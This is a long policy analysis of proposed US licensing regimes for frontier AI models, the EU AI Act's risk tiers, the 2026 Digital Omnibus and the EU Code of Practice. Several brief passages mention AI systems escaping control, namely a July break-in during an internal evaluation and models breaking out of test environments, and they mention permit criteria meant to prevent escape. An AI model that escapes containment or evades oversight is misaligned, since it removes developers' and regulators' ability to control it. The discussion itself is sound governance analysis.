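| Low concern | Fewer than 10^24 operations in the final training run | None |
| Medium concern | At least 10^24 operations | Register the training plan, test every month, and stop and report if the model scores 80% on any of several listed benchmarks |
| High concern | A capability that could pose major security risks, or capabilities at or very near the frontier | Separate permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment |
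| Extremely high concern | For a new agency to define within 12 months | Stricter deployment requirements, due within 30 months |

The draft used compute only to separate the bottom two classes and used capabilities to define the rest. At Heim and Koessler's price, reaching the lowest threshold of 10^24 operations cost about $700,000 in 2024, so a fairly small company could have had to submit monthly tests to the government. Even thezvi, who supported most of the draft's core ideas, thought this threshold should have been higher.

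In its next version, by contrast, the Center for AI Policy (2025) exempted developers that spent less than $1 billion on training. Independent auditors would have certified a model's safeguards, and a new federal office would have reviewed the audit and could have demanded more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit.

Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King released their own framework a week after the 2024 model bill. The *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (AGORA, 2024) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations that are either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. It would have required developers to notify the government before training and obtain a licence before release.

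Under this framework, a model's assessed risk determined how widely its developer could share it. A low-risk model could get a licence for open release, while a riskier one might get a licence only for vetted customers or limited public use. The FRONTIER Act instead bases its tiers on the developer's finances. The framework's evaluation would have considered only safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) urged the senators to add the risk that developers lose control of autonomous systems, which could be catastrophic even if nobody meant any harm.

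The bill that followed in December 2024 dropped the release tiers. Under the text in AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a developer would have run a government-designed evaluation and submitted the results. A new Under Secretary of Commerce could then have opened a review of up to 90 days and prohibited deployment if the developer had not sufficiently reduced the risks. Anyone who knowingly defied a prohibition would have faced up to ten years in prison.

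That is closer to a veto than a licence, because a developer could release a model if the Under Secretary declined to review it. The bill did not say whether a developer had to wait during a review, and left such timelines to regulations.

### Mandatory testing, 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which sets a single threshold of 10^26 operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers above it would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. The penalty for deploying a model without complying would be at least $1 million a day. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different threshold, but only Congress could adopt it. The programme would end after seven years unless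 Congress renewed it.

Press reports differ on whether a model has to pass the bill's tests. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) says a developer could not sell a system until it met the bill's safety criteria. Biometric Update's more detailed account ties deployment to taking part in the programme and mentions no pass mark. The second reading fits the rest of the bill better. Under the text on Congress.wiki, the department would use its test results to recommend licensing requirements later, which would be odd if the bill already required a licence.

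Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, a stronger version of mandatory review, on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before its first release and again after any substantial modification. They would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but could deploy it without doing so if the government missed its deadline.

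Nine days later, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, which appears to contain neither licences nor tiers. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the announcement from Jacobs's office, lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy said the bill would bring in outsiders to check developers' work and leave room for states to set their own safeguards.

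| Proposal | What has to happen before release | Time limit for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | Licence | None given |
| Center for AI Policy model bill (2024) | Up to four permits, depending on the class | 60 days per application |
| Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework (2024) | Licence that sets how widely the model can go | None given |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | Developer's own evaluation, then a possible prohibition | 90 days |
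| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Government testing | None reported |
| American AI Security Act (2026) | NSA review | 30 days, with a possible 30 more |
| SAFE AI Act outline (2026) | No approval announced | None |

### One model under the 2024 model bill

Suppose a laboratory well behind the frontier plans a model with a final training run of 5 × 10^24 operations. The Center for AI Policy's bill initially puts the model in the medium class. The laboratory registers who is training the model, where, for what purpose and the maximum compute they will use, and then tests it every month. If the model scores 82% on a listed benchmark in the third month, the laboratory has to stop training and report, and the model moves into the high class.

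The laboratory now needs a permit for its particular set of chips, another to resume training and a third to hold the weights. For each application, the agency picks three judges at random, and private technical evaluators help them score it. For the training permit, the judges consider which capabilities the laboratory expects and why those would be safe, what it will do if the forecast is wrong, and how it will keep the model from escaping. If the laboratory files all three applications together and each takes the full 60 days, training resumes after two months.

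Once the model is finished, the laboratory applies to sell access to the public. The evaluators find that the model refuses most dangerous requests but sometimes gives useful advice on growing a virus. The judges can reject the application, ask for revisions or attach conditions. In this example they let the laboratory sell access to 2,000 vetted companies, provided it buys liability insurance and pays an outside firm to test its security.

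The permit covers only that version of the model and that set of users, so opening it to the public would require another application. Getting approval to publish the weights would be even harder. thezvi counts eight considerations for deployment and thinks an open model would fail five of them, partly because the developer couldn't trace its use or shut it down. The draft nevertheless barred automatic refusals for open models.

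After a refusal, the laboratory could appeal to a board, which could consider the case afresh, and then to the courts. Training the model despite the refusal would be a felony.

The laboratory could not have calculated at any point whether it would get its permits, because the draft listed what the judges should consider but left the scoring to the new agency. A developer could therefore know its class in advance, at least at the lower levels, and still spend millions of dollars on a model it might never be able to sell.

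### The case for degrees

A developer can't take back weights it has published, which is the strongest reason to require permission before publication. The reason to grant permission by degree is that officials who can only approve or refuse will often have two bad options.

Suppose full public release of a model would bring $10 billion in benefits but carry a 2% chance of $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $20 billion. Release to vetted customers would bring $4 billion in benefits and cut the chance to 0.1%, an expected loss of $1 billion. Under a simple licence, an official should refuse release, and the public would get none of the benefits. A graded licence would let the official approve the limited release, for an expected net gain of $3 billion. The first customers' experience would also provide evidence about whether to widen access.

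Another argument is that Washington already stops some releases without a licensing law. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI wants Congress to legislate, so it has a reason to stress this, but at least one case is well documented. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* attributes the June suspension of Anthropic's models to export controls. If officials will hold models back anyway, developers would be better off with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal.

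### Objections and replies

Licensing could protect the largest developers. They can afford lawyers for four permits, and the 2024 model bill would have scored applicants partly on their resources and reputation. thezvi warned that this could lock out newcomers or let an administration punish a company it disliked.

Supporters reply by pointing to conflict-of-interest rules. Blumenthal and Hawley called for strong ones. The model bill barred anyone who had worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years from senior posts, and it barred senior officials from owning AI stocks and, for three years after leaving, from lobbying. It also exempted research and open-source projects from fees. The conflict-of-interest rules would make it harder for companies to buy influence, but they wouldn't help a new company that lost points for having no track record. The simplest remedy for that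 would be to drop reputation from the score. Excluding recent laboratory staff would keep out many of the people best able to judge an application.

If a model would earn $5 million a day, a 60-day review delays $300 million in sales, which is probably far more than the review itself costs. Appeals lengthen the delay. Under the December 2024 bill, a developer that received a prohibition, asked for a second review and then appealed to the Secretary of Commerce could have waited about nine months.

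The model bill addressed this with a form of less than two pages for specialised systems such as weather forecasting and fraud detection. The form would spare many harmless products but would not help frontier developers, who have the most to lose from waiting. The American AI Security Act protects them better because it lets them release a model if the government is late. However, an overloaded agency would then let models through without a completed review, and it would be most overloaded when many new models arrived at once.

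A graded licence needs a way to tell low-risk models from high-risk ones, and Koessler and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet estimate the probabilities reliably. Similarly, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said of the Blumenthal–Hawley framework that appropriate licensing would first require definitions of its key elements.

The December 2024 bill partly answered this by comparing each model with a baseline, defined as what a person could do without access to a frontier model. If 5 of 100 novices completed a dangerous laboratory procedure without the model and 12 did with it, the model would have raised the success rate by seven percentage points. Officials would still have to decide whether that increase was too large. The method is also of little use for assessing the risk that a model escapes on its own, because there is no human attempt to compare it with.

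The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommends standardised risk tiers with matching safeguards, and wants developers to reassess a model repeatedly from before training until after release. It admits that nobody can yet measure benefits well enough to compare them with risks. Licensing could still work with rough tiers, as officials in other fields do, but more licensing decisions would be open to dispute and more would end up in court.

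One person told the Washington Examiner, speaking about the June draft of the FRONTIER Act, that a bill is "just words on paper" without federal workers to pursue it. The December 2024 bill authorised $50 million and let the new office hire up to 50 people outside ordinary civil-service rules.

That might have been enough for its narrow scope. Kumar and Manning's median estimate for 2026 is about 17 new models above 10^26, so if each review took 90 days, about four would be under way at a time. The 2024 model bill would have needed many more people. If each of those 17 models needed four permits, and each permit took 60 days, the work would keep about 11 panels and 34 judges busy all year, before counting smaller models and new versions. The draft let the agency pay up to 150% of normal federal salaries for many posts, but leading laboratories still offer far more.

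The group's 2025 version proposed using private auditors, which would reduce the load. But ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that no independent market for this work exists yet, so the government would have to do the checking first and hand it over gradually. If so, private auditors can't solve the shortage in the years when a new agency would need them most. The shortage seems the most serious of the four objections. Congress could fix it by appropriating money, but would have to do so before the licensing duty took effect.

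### Why Congress has enacted none of them

More detailed licensing plans found less support in Congress. *Politico Pro* reported that the 2024 model bill had no congressional sponsors, according to the LessWrong post *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an unconstitutional "system of prior restraint", meaning government censorship before publication. The senators' bill came out two weeks before that Congress ended and expired with it.

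Licensing also requires more of legislators than disclosure does, since they have to create and fund an agency and give it power over some of the country's most valuable companies. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes Congress as divided and heavily lobbied. By October 2026, Congress had not passed a law to regulate frontier AI. President Trump's policy has relied mainly on voluntary pledges. In June he ordered agencies to set up a framework under which developers can give the government up to 30 days of early access to their models. According to MeriTalk, the order states that this doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

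The break-in at Hugging Face in July gave advocates of binding rules a real incident to cite. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. On 16 September, ARI and 19 other organisations asked the Senate for mandatory independent evaluations and for safety standards set by the government instead of the companies. Jacobs also cited models that break out of test environments when she announced the SAFE AI Act.

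Most demands have been for testing, audits and emergency powers. Few of the new proposals would make a developer wait for permission, and Gottheimer's comes closest to doing so. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Democrats will hold 56 of the Senate's 100 seats, according to Lau and colleagues, but most bills need 60 votes there, and Trump could veto any bill that passes. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

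The incidents also weaken the case for licensing the release of models, as most of these proposals would. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal evaluation, so a licence for release would have come too late. The 2024 model bill is an exception, because its training permit depended partly on how the developer would prevent an escape. The September letter similarly calls for scrutiny before both internal and external deployment. A licence for internal use would let officials impose conditions before an internal evaluation began. It would also require them to supervise daily work inside the laboratories, which would take far more staff than reviewing a few releases a year.

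## How the EU AI Act sorts uses, and whether the sorting follows risk

Most of the EU AI Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for, whereas the American licensing proposals mostly sort models. A system is a finished product, such as a hiring tool or a chatbot, and may contain one or more models. Because the Act sorts systems by use, a company can face heavy obligations for a program that took almost no computing to train. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, describes the Act as regulating systems according to the risks they pose, which legal scholars dispute, and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

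### The sorting procedure

A provider first checks the prohibitions. Article 5 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the original text of the Act, bans eight practices, including social scoring, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Some bans depend on harm. Manipulative techniques, for example, are banned only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The ban on inferring employees' emotions has no such condition.

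If Article 5 doesn't ban the system, the provider has to work out whether it is high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes to that classification. One covers products regulated under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. A system is high-risk by this route if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and if an outside body must assess the product.

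The other route covers the uses in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. Within each area, the annex covers only the particular uses it names. For example, the European Union's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024) lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not for car insurance.

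The provider of an Annex III system can then try the exception in Article 6(3). The system must pose no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing decisions, and it must do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless someone properly reviews it
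- prepare for an assessment that a person will make

The exception never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as how well they work. Providers decide for themselves whether the exception applies, but they must document their reasoning and register the system.

According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout development, write detailed technical documentation, check that the system meets the Act's requirements, affix the CE mark and register the system. For Annex III uses other than biometrics, the provider normally does this check itself, so it does not need a licence. The organisation that uses the system (the "deployer") must assign competent people to oversee it and tell people when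 it helps decide their cases.

Article 50 adds transparency duties, such as labelling deepfakes and telling people they are talking to a machine. All other systems have almost no duties under the Act.

| Group | Examples | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work | Don't sell or use it | February 2025; two newer bans from 2 December 2026 |
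| High-risk by use (Annex III) | Scoring job applicants, assessing creditworthiness | Risk management, documentation, human oversight, registration | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk by product (Annex I) | AI in medical devices and lifts | Much the same, within the product's existing safety checks | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency | Chatbots, image generators | Tell people, mark the output | 2 August 2026, with four more months for marking by older systems |
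| Everything else | Spam filters, video games | Support for staff's AI literacy | February 2025 |

A system can fall into more than one of these groups, although officials often draw them as a pyramid, which suggests that each system belongs to a single level. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk, and applicants must also be told that it is a machine.

### Three systems classified

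#### A CV-screening tool

Suppose a company sells a tool that reads CVs and copies each applicant's degrees, employers and dates into a table. Annex III includes systems for analysing and filtering job applications, so the company needs the exception for narrow procedural tasks. It has a good claim, because the tool doesn't judge anyone. Freshfields, a law firm, cites converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of such a task.

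The company then adds a feature that hides applicants with less than five years of relevant experience. This is hard to reconcile with the requirement not to materially influence decisions, even if the company describes it as preparation for the recruiter's decision. If an employer receives 10,000 applications and the tool misreads 4% of them because of career breaks or unusual job titles, it could hide up to 400 people whom the recruiter would have wanted to see. The feature may also count as profiling, because the tool evaluates whose experience is relevant.

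If the company adds a score out of 100 for each applicant, the tool is almost certainly high-risk, because it now profiles people and the exception no longer applies. This is true even if a recruiter makes the final choice. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that human oversight is one of the duties for high-risk systems and doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk. BRCC's *When does AI become “high-risk”?* predicts that regulators will look at how far decision-makers rely on rankings and scores in practice.

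The company also can't avoid the duties by selling the table and the score as separate programs, because the Commission's draft treats programs as one system if their joint output influences a decision.

#### A boiler controller

Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* shows that an AI component can be high-risk because of what happens when it fails, whatever its purpose. Its example is similar to a household gas boiler that uses AI to burn fuel more efficiently. If the AI failed, the boiler could release carbon monoxide, catch fire or explode. A smart thermostat would normally fall outside the category if its failure would only leave a house cold or raise the bill.

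#### An airline chatbot

An airline chatbot that answers questions about baggage allowances isn't on either high-risk list. The provider must design it so that customers know they are talking to AI, unless that is obvious, and must mark its generated text in a form that software can detect. If the airline later used the same chatbot to choose among applicants for cabin crew, it would become high-risk.

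The details of these classifications could still change. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission extended its consultation on the draft to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

### When a general-purpose model is inside

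If the company builds its CV scorer on another firm's general-purpose model, the Act imposes duties based on both the model and its use. The CV company has the duties for high-risk systems. If the model took more than 10^25 operations to train, its developer normally has both the basic and the upper-tier duties for general-purpose models.

The two sets of duties deal with different harms, so they overlap less than they might seem to. The model's developer might test whether the model can help someone make a pathogen, while the company that uses the model to score CVs has to test whether its scores are unfair to women or older applicants. The developer doesn't have to test for that unfairness in every product others build on its model.

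But the company needs the developer's help, because it can't examine the model's training data itself and an update to the model could suddenly change every applicant's score. Article 25(4) requires the two to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the high-risk provider needs. Suppliers of most free and open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of open general-purpose models are not. It is unclear how they could comply, since they may never find out who has downloaded their models.

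Companies rarely fine-tune a model enough to become its provider, but they can become the provider of a high-risk system without using any training compute. According to Data Protection Report, using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose or creating an agent to sift CVs can be enough. An employer could therefore take on a provider's duties by writing short instructions for its office chatbot to sift CVs.

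When that happens, the chatbot's original provider stops being the provider of that system. It must still supply documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. Chatbot providers therefore have a good reason to forbid such uses.

Providers may find it hard to exclude high-risk uses convincingly. Under paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft, a system presented as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently limits or excludes high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. DLA Piper (2026) calls this a potentially high bar, since many providers advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions.

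Two companies could sell the same chatbot, and only the one whose brochure shows a recruiter using it to rank candidates would be providing a high-risk system. The classification therefore depends on marketing as well as on what the product can do. This makes some sense, because people are more likely to use a product in the ways its seller suggests.

Who supervises an AI system depends on who built the system and the model inside it. If the same corporate group provides both, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises both. Otherwise the AI Office supervises the model, and a national authority usually supervises the system. National authorities also supervise systems in some sensitive areas, such as critical infrastructure and the justice system, even when one group built everything. The CV company would deal with a national authority, which might have to judge a hiring tool without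 any power over the model inside it.

The Commission can already enforce the model developer's duties, but the CV company's duties do not begin until December 2027.

### What "risk-based" should mean

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. A risk-based law should therefore impose stricter duties as either one rises, judge both on evidence, and revise its judgements when the evidence changes. The Act does fairly well on severity. Social scoring is illegal, a medical device needs thorough checks, and a spam filter needs almost none. Fines follow the same order, with a maximum of 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices and 3% for most other violations.

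The Act is much less sensitive to probability and scale. Suppose one CV scorer ranks 50 applicants a year for a bakery, another ranks 2 million for a supermarket chain, and each wrongly rejects 1%. The first would wrongly reject one person every two years and the second 20,000 people a year. The Act classifies both as high-risk and gives their providers the same list of duties. If the first tool had ten times the error rate, its classification wouldn't change.

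The Commission must review the Act's prohibitions and Annex III every year, and it can add uses to Annex III without new legislation. But the new uses must fall within the eight existing areas and be at least as risky as those already listed. If a serious danger appeared outside those areas, the EU would have to amend the Act. The Commission can also remove uses that no longer pose significant risks, as long as this doesn't reduce the overall level of protection. It does not appear to have used either power by late 2026.

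### Fixed lists and political choices

The simplest explanation for the Act's weakness on probability is that legislators assigned the risk levels in advance. *The European Risk-Based Approaches* (De Gregorio and Dunn, 2022) describes this approach as top-down, because the legislature decides which uses are risky and providers look up which level applies. It contrasts this with the EU's data protection law, under which each organisation assesses the risk of its own use of personal data. Article 6(3) of the AI Act lets a provider argue that a listed system is not high-risk, but a provider of an unlisted system has no duty to assess whether it is as dangerous as the listed ones.

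Mahler's *Between Risk Management and Proportionality* (2022), written about the Commission's original proposal, separates two ideas that the phrase "risk-based" tends to combine. Risk management means identifying possible harms, estimating them and deciding what to do about them. Proportionality is a legal principle that limits how much a law can demand for a given purpose. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to practise risk management, but its risk levels mainly reflect the legislature's judgement about proportionality. This seems the most accurate description of the Act, and it explains why the law can look risk-based to its drafters but arbitrary to someone just inside a category.

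Martin Ebers, a law professor, criticizes the Act's sorting most directly in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He supports risk-based regulation but objects that the Act's categories are closed, that legislators set them with too little empirical evidence, and that nobody assesses cases individually.

Some of the Act's exemptions look more like political settlements than findings about risk. Annex III covers credit scoring but exempts systems for detecting financial fraud, although a false accusation of fraud can lead a bank to close someone's account. The Act also excludes military systems, mainly because defence is a matter for the member states. Neither exemption is necessarily wrong, but neither follows from an estimate of the probability and severity of harm.

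The jumps between levels, called notches in theoretical terms, are a related problem. When the CV company adds a score to its table, its duties grow from documenting and registering the tool to everything required of a high-risk provider. The score may add real danger, but a few lines of code could trigger the same duties whether employers rely heavily on the score or barely look at it.

#### The defence of lists

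One argument for a fixed list is that a provider can check whether its system is on it. If each company had to estimate the probability that its system would violate someone's rights, estimates would differ even among honest companies, and dishonest companies would choose low ones. A fixed list also reassures providers whose systems aren't on it. The Commission's draft, as quoted by Modulos, a compliance software company, describes Annex III as an exhaustive list meant to avoid "unnecessary regulatory burdens" for most systems in the areas it covers.

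Defenders can also point out that the Act scales duties to risk within the high-risk group. A provider must base its risk management on the harms its own system could cause, so the supermarket's CV scorer should need much more testing than the bakery's. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* also reads the Act's controls as proportional, becoming stricter as severity increases. It recognises that these controls will need further guidance and delegated acts to stay effective as the technology changes.

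This is a good answer to the complaint that every high-risk system gets the same treatment. It doesn't help with dangerous systems that are missing from the list, because their providers have no duty to manage risk. The argument that the list is predictable is also weaker than it looks. Companies can easily find "recruitment" on the list, but the exception depends on phrases such as "materially influencing", which are standards rather than rules.

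*The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* observes that industry has celebrated the risk-based approach, unsurprisingly, since it leaves most AI alone. Industry groups have also used criticism of the approach for their own purposes. CCIA, the technology trade association, promoted Ebers's study while warning other legislatures not to adopt the EU's approach without careful consideration. Ebers is more optimistic and argues that the Commission can fix much of the problem through guidelines and other tools already in the Act.

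### Benefits, rights and acceptable harm

Ebers also objects that the Act sorts systems by their dangers without weighing their benefits. Suppose an AI system for sorting emergency patients would save 40 lives a year across a country's hospitals and cause three deaths through its mistakes. Annex III classifies it as high-risk because of what it does, without considering the 40 lives it would save. If compliance delays the system by six months, about 18 more people die than would have without the delay.

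That calculation leaves out the possibility that the six months of checks would prevent some of the three deaths, or show that the figure of 40 was too optimistic. Still, a law that never counted benefits would tend to require too much caution in medicine and other fields where AI could do a lot of good.

The objection is only partly right about the final text. Article 7 requires the Commission to consider the size and likelihood of a use's benefits when deciding whether to add it to Annex III, though the legislature published no such assessment of its own initial list. A high-risk classification also doesn't ban a system, so a provider can still sell a beneficial one. Ignoring benefits matters more for the prohibitions, because a banned practice is unlawful however beneficial it is, unless an exception applies.

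Many defenders of the Act think benefits shouldn't count when rights are at stake. If a hiring tool saves an employer €10 million but unlawfully rejects 100 people because of their ethnicity, the savings don't make the rejections acceptable. In their view, rights exist partly to prevent such trade-offs. The argument is convincing for discrimination and social scoring, but it doesn't cover the whole Act. Boiler safety involves ordinary trade-offs between danger and cost, and the legislature weighed benefits when it allowed police to use live facial recognition in public places to find missing persons and prevent attacks, as exceptions to a general ban.

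A different criticism is that the Act protects rights with methods designed for unsafe products. Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), argues that risk regulation carries assumptions from the fields where it developed. Regulators usually assume that people will adopt a technology, and try to reduce the harm. Risk regulation also works best for harms that are measurable across a population, and does little to compensate individuals. It's much harder to write a technical standard for how much unfairness in hiring is acceptable than for how much force a toy must withstand before a part breaks off.

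For most types of Annex III system, the Act lets a person significantly affected by a decision based on the system ask the deployer for an explanation. Anyone can also complain to an authority. But the Act gives no right to compensation, and the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. A rejected applicant seeking compensation would have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

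Someone also has to decide when a high-risk system is safe enough. The Commission's proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) argues that this is unworkable if regulators read it narrowly, because one more precaution is nearly always possible. It favours a reasonableness test, under which a provider could stop when the burden of further precautions would far outweigh their benefit. It adds that such judgements need guidance from regulators and input from the people affected, since engineers have no special authority to decide how much harm others should bear.

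Suppose the CV company finds that its tool wrongly rejects 6% of qualified women and 4% of qualified men. It could halve the gap for €50,000 and close it for another €3 million. Under the first test it should probably spend the whole sum. Under the second it might stop after €50,000, which some people would find sensible and others would see as putting a price on equality. The final Act requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible", and to judge the remaining risk "acceptable". This moves some way toward reasonableness, but the Act does not specify who should find the remaining error rates for women and men acceptable, or by what measure.

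For now, much of the answer will come from European standards bodies, because a provider that follows their official standards is presumed to comply. By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

### How many systems are high-risk

The Commission's 2021 impact assessment assumed that 5% to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk. The best-known attempt to check this is *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), by the appliedAI Institute, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI. The institute compared 106 AI systems used in business functions such as marketing, human resources and accounting with the draft law. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not classify the remaining 40%.

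The true share in that sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, depending on how the unclear cases turned out. The result is better evidence that specialists had trouble applying the categories than that the Act covers more than the Commission expected, though it is often cited for the second claim. The specialists' difficulty weakens the argument that the lists are predictable.

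The sample was not random and left out most AI in consumer products and public administration, so its percentages can't be applied to all AI systems. Since the sample was taken, legislators have finalized the exception in Article 6(3), which should have moved some of the unclear cases out of the high-risk group. The Commission's interpretation of general-purpose systems could add others to it.

*Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (Hauer, Krafft and colleagues, 2023) used a different sample, drawn from an online catalogue of German AI products and projects. Experts in law and computer science classified the sample and found that the proposal would have regulated only about 30% of it. They too complained that some provisions were unclear. The 30% includes systems with only transparency duties, so it isn't comparable with appliedAI's 18%. The researchers acknowledge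 that the catalogue was not representative.

Later work has tried to automate the sorting. *ExploreGen* (Herdel and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to generate possible uses of facial recognition and classify them under the Act. The AI practitioners who reviewed the results rated about 95% of the classifications as accurate. That suggests software could help a company make a first guess, but practitioners' ratings aren't legal rulings. Because the uses were invented, the study can't show how many real systems are high-risk.

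There appears to be no representative count of high-risk systems under the Act's final text. The EU's public database may eventually allow one, since providers will have to register most Annex III systems as well as those they exempt under Article 6(3). But a count would not show whether the systems with heavy duties are the dangerous ones. To test that, researchers would have to compare the harm caused by systems on the Annex III list with the harm caused by those left off it.

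### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, amended the Act before most of the high-risk duties had begun. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the duties for Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. Its recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and late preparation by national authorities. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research.

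The delay makes administrative sense, because companies would otherwise have had to comply before they knew what compliance required. It is harder to justify by risk, because it applies equally to a system that helps police assess suspects and to one that sorts applications for evening classes. Legislators could have kept the earlier date for the most harmful uses.

Other changes narrow the product route. Legislators conceded that the old definition of a "safety component" could make systems high-risk "beyond what is justified by the risk-based approach". A component used only for convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts unless its failure would endanger health or safety, so the boiler controller still counts. A product that needs outside assessment only because it might cause radio interference, without affecting health or safety, now falls outside the high-risk category.

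Under the Omnibus, the Act's high-risk duties also no longer apply directly to machinery, such as factory robots. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. For other products, it can limit the Act's duties where existing safety law gives the same protection. These changes address a common complaint about duplication, but manufacturers won't know how much work this will save them until the Commission writes the details.

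Smaller companies can also use a simplified form for technical documentation and match the complexity of their quality management to their size. The duty on AI literacy now requires companies to support their staff's learning, but not to guarantee any particular result. Registration is shorter for systems that rely on the Article 6(3) exception, which makes the exception slightly more attractive because the high-risk duties it avoids remain largely the same.

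The Omnibus made the law stricter in one area. From 2 December 2026, Article 5 also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers products made for that purpose, as well as a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

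This ban is closer to a risk test than most of the Act. An image generator is illegal without good filters but has only transparency duties with them, so the provider can lower the system's risk level by making harm less likely. The ban also shows that legislators can respond to evidence of a new harm, though they had to amend the Act to do so.

The new dates also determine which existing systems are exempt from the high-risk duties. A system already on the market before the relevant date has to meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and the Omnibus confirms that selling one unit before that date exempts later units of the same type. A company that starts selling a CV scorer to private employers in November 2027 could keep selling it indefinitely without meeting those duties if it didn't significantly change the design. A competitor launching an identical product a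 month later would have to comply in full. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. For other systems, the exemption may not last long, since few companies can leave AI software unchanged for years, and replacing the model inside it would probably count as a significant change.

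## The EU Code of Practice and the tiers developers define

EU legislators themselves set the risk levels for uses of AI. For general-purpose models, they set one main threshold, at 10^25 operations, and required providers of models above it to assess and reduce risk. A voluntary code of practice adds graduated levels above that threshold, which each developer defines for itself.

### Who wrote the Code and who signed it

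The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Nine of them wrote the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which contains ten commitments. The Commission had appointed them, and in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu they say they have experience in industry, academia and policymaking. One of the nine, Markus Anderljung, had also co-written the 2024 paper by Koessler and colleagues, which recommended capability thresholds as the main trigger for extra safeguards, and the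 chapter follows that advice closely.

Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the code's first signatories on 1 August 2025. The list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page now has 21, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. An earlier copy of the list had 28 names. Eight of those are no longer listed, none of them a leading developer.

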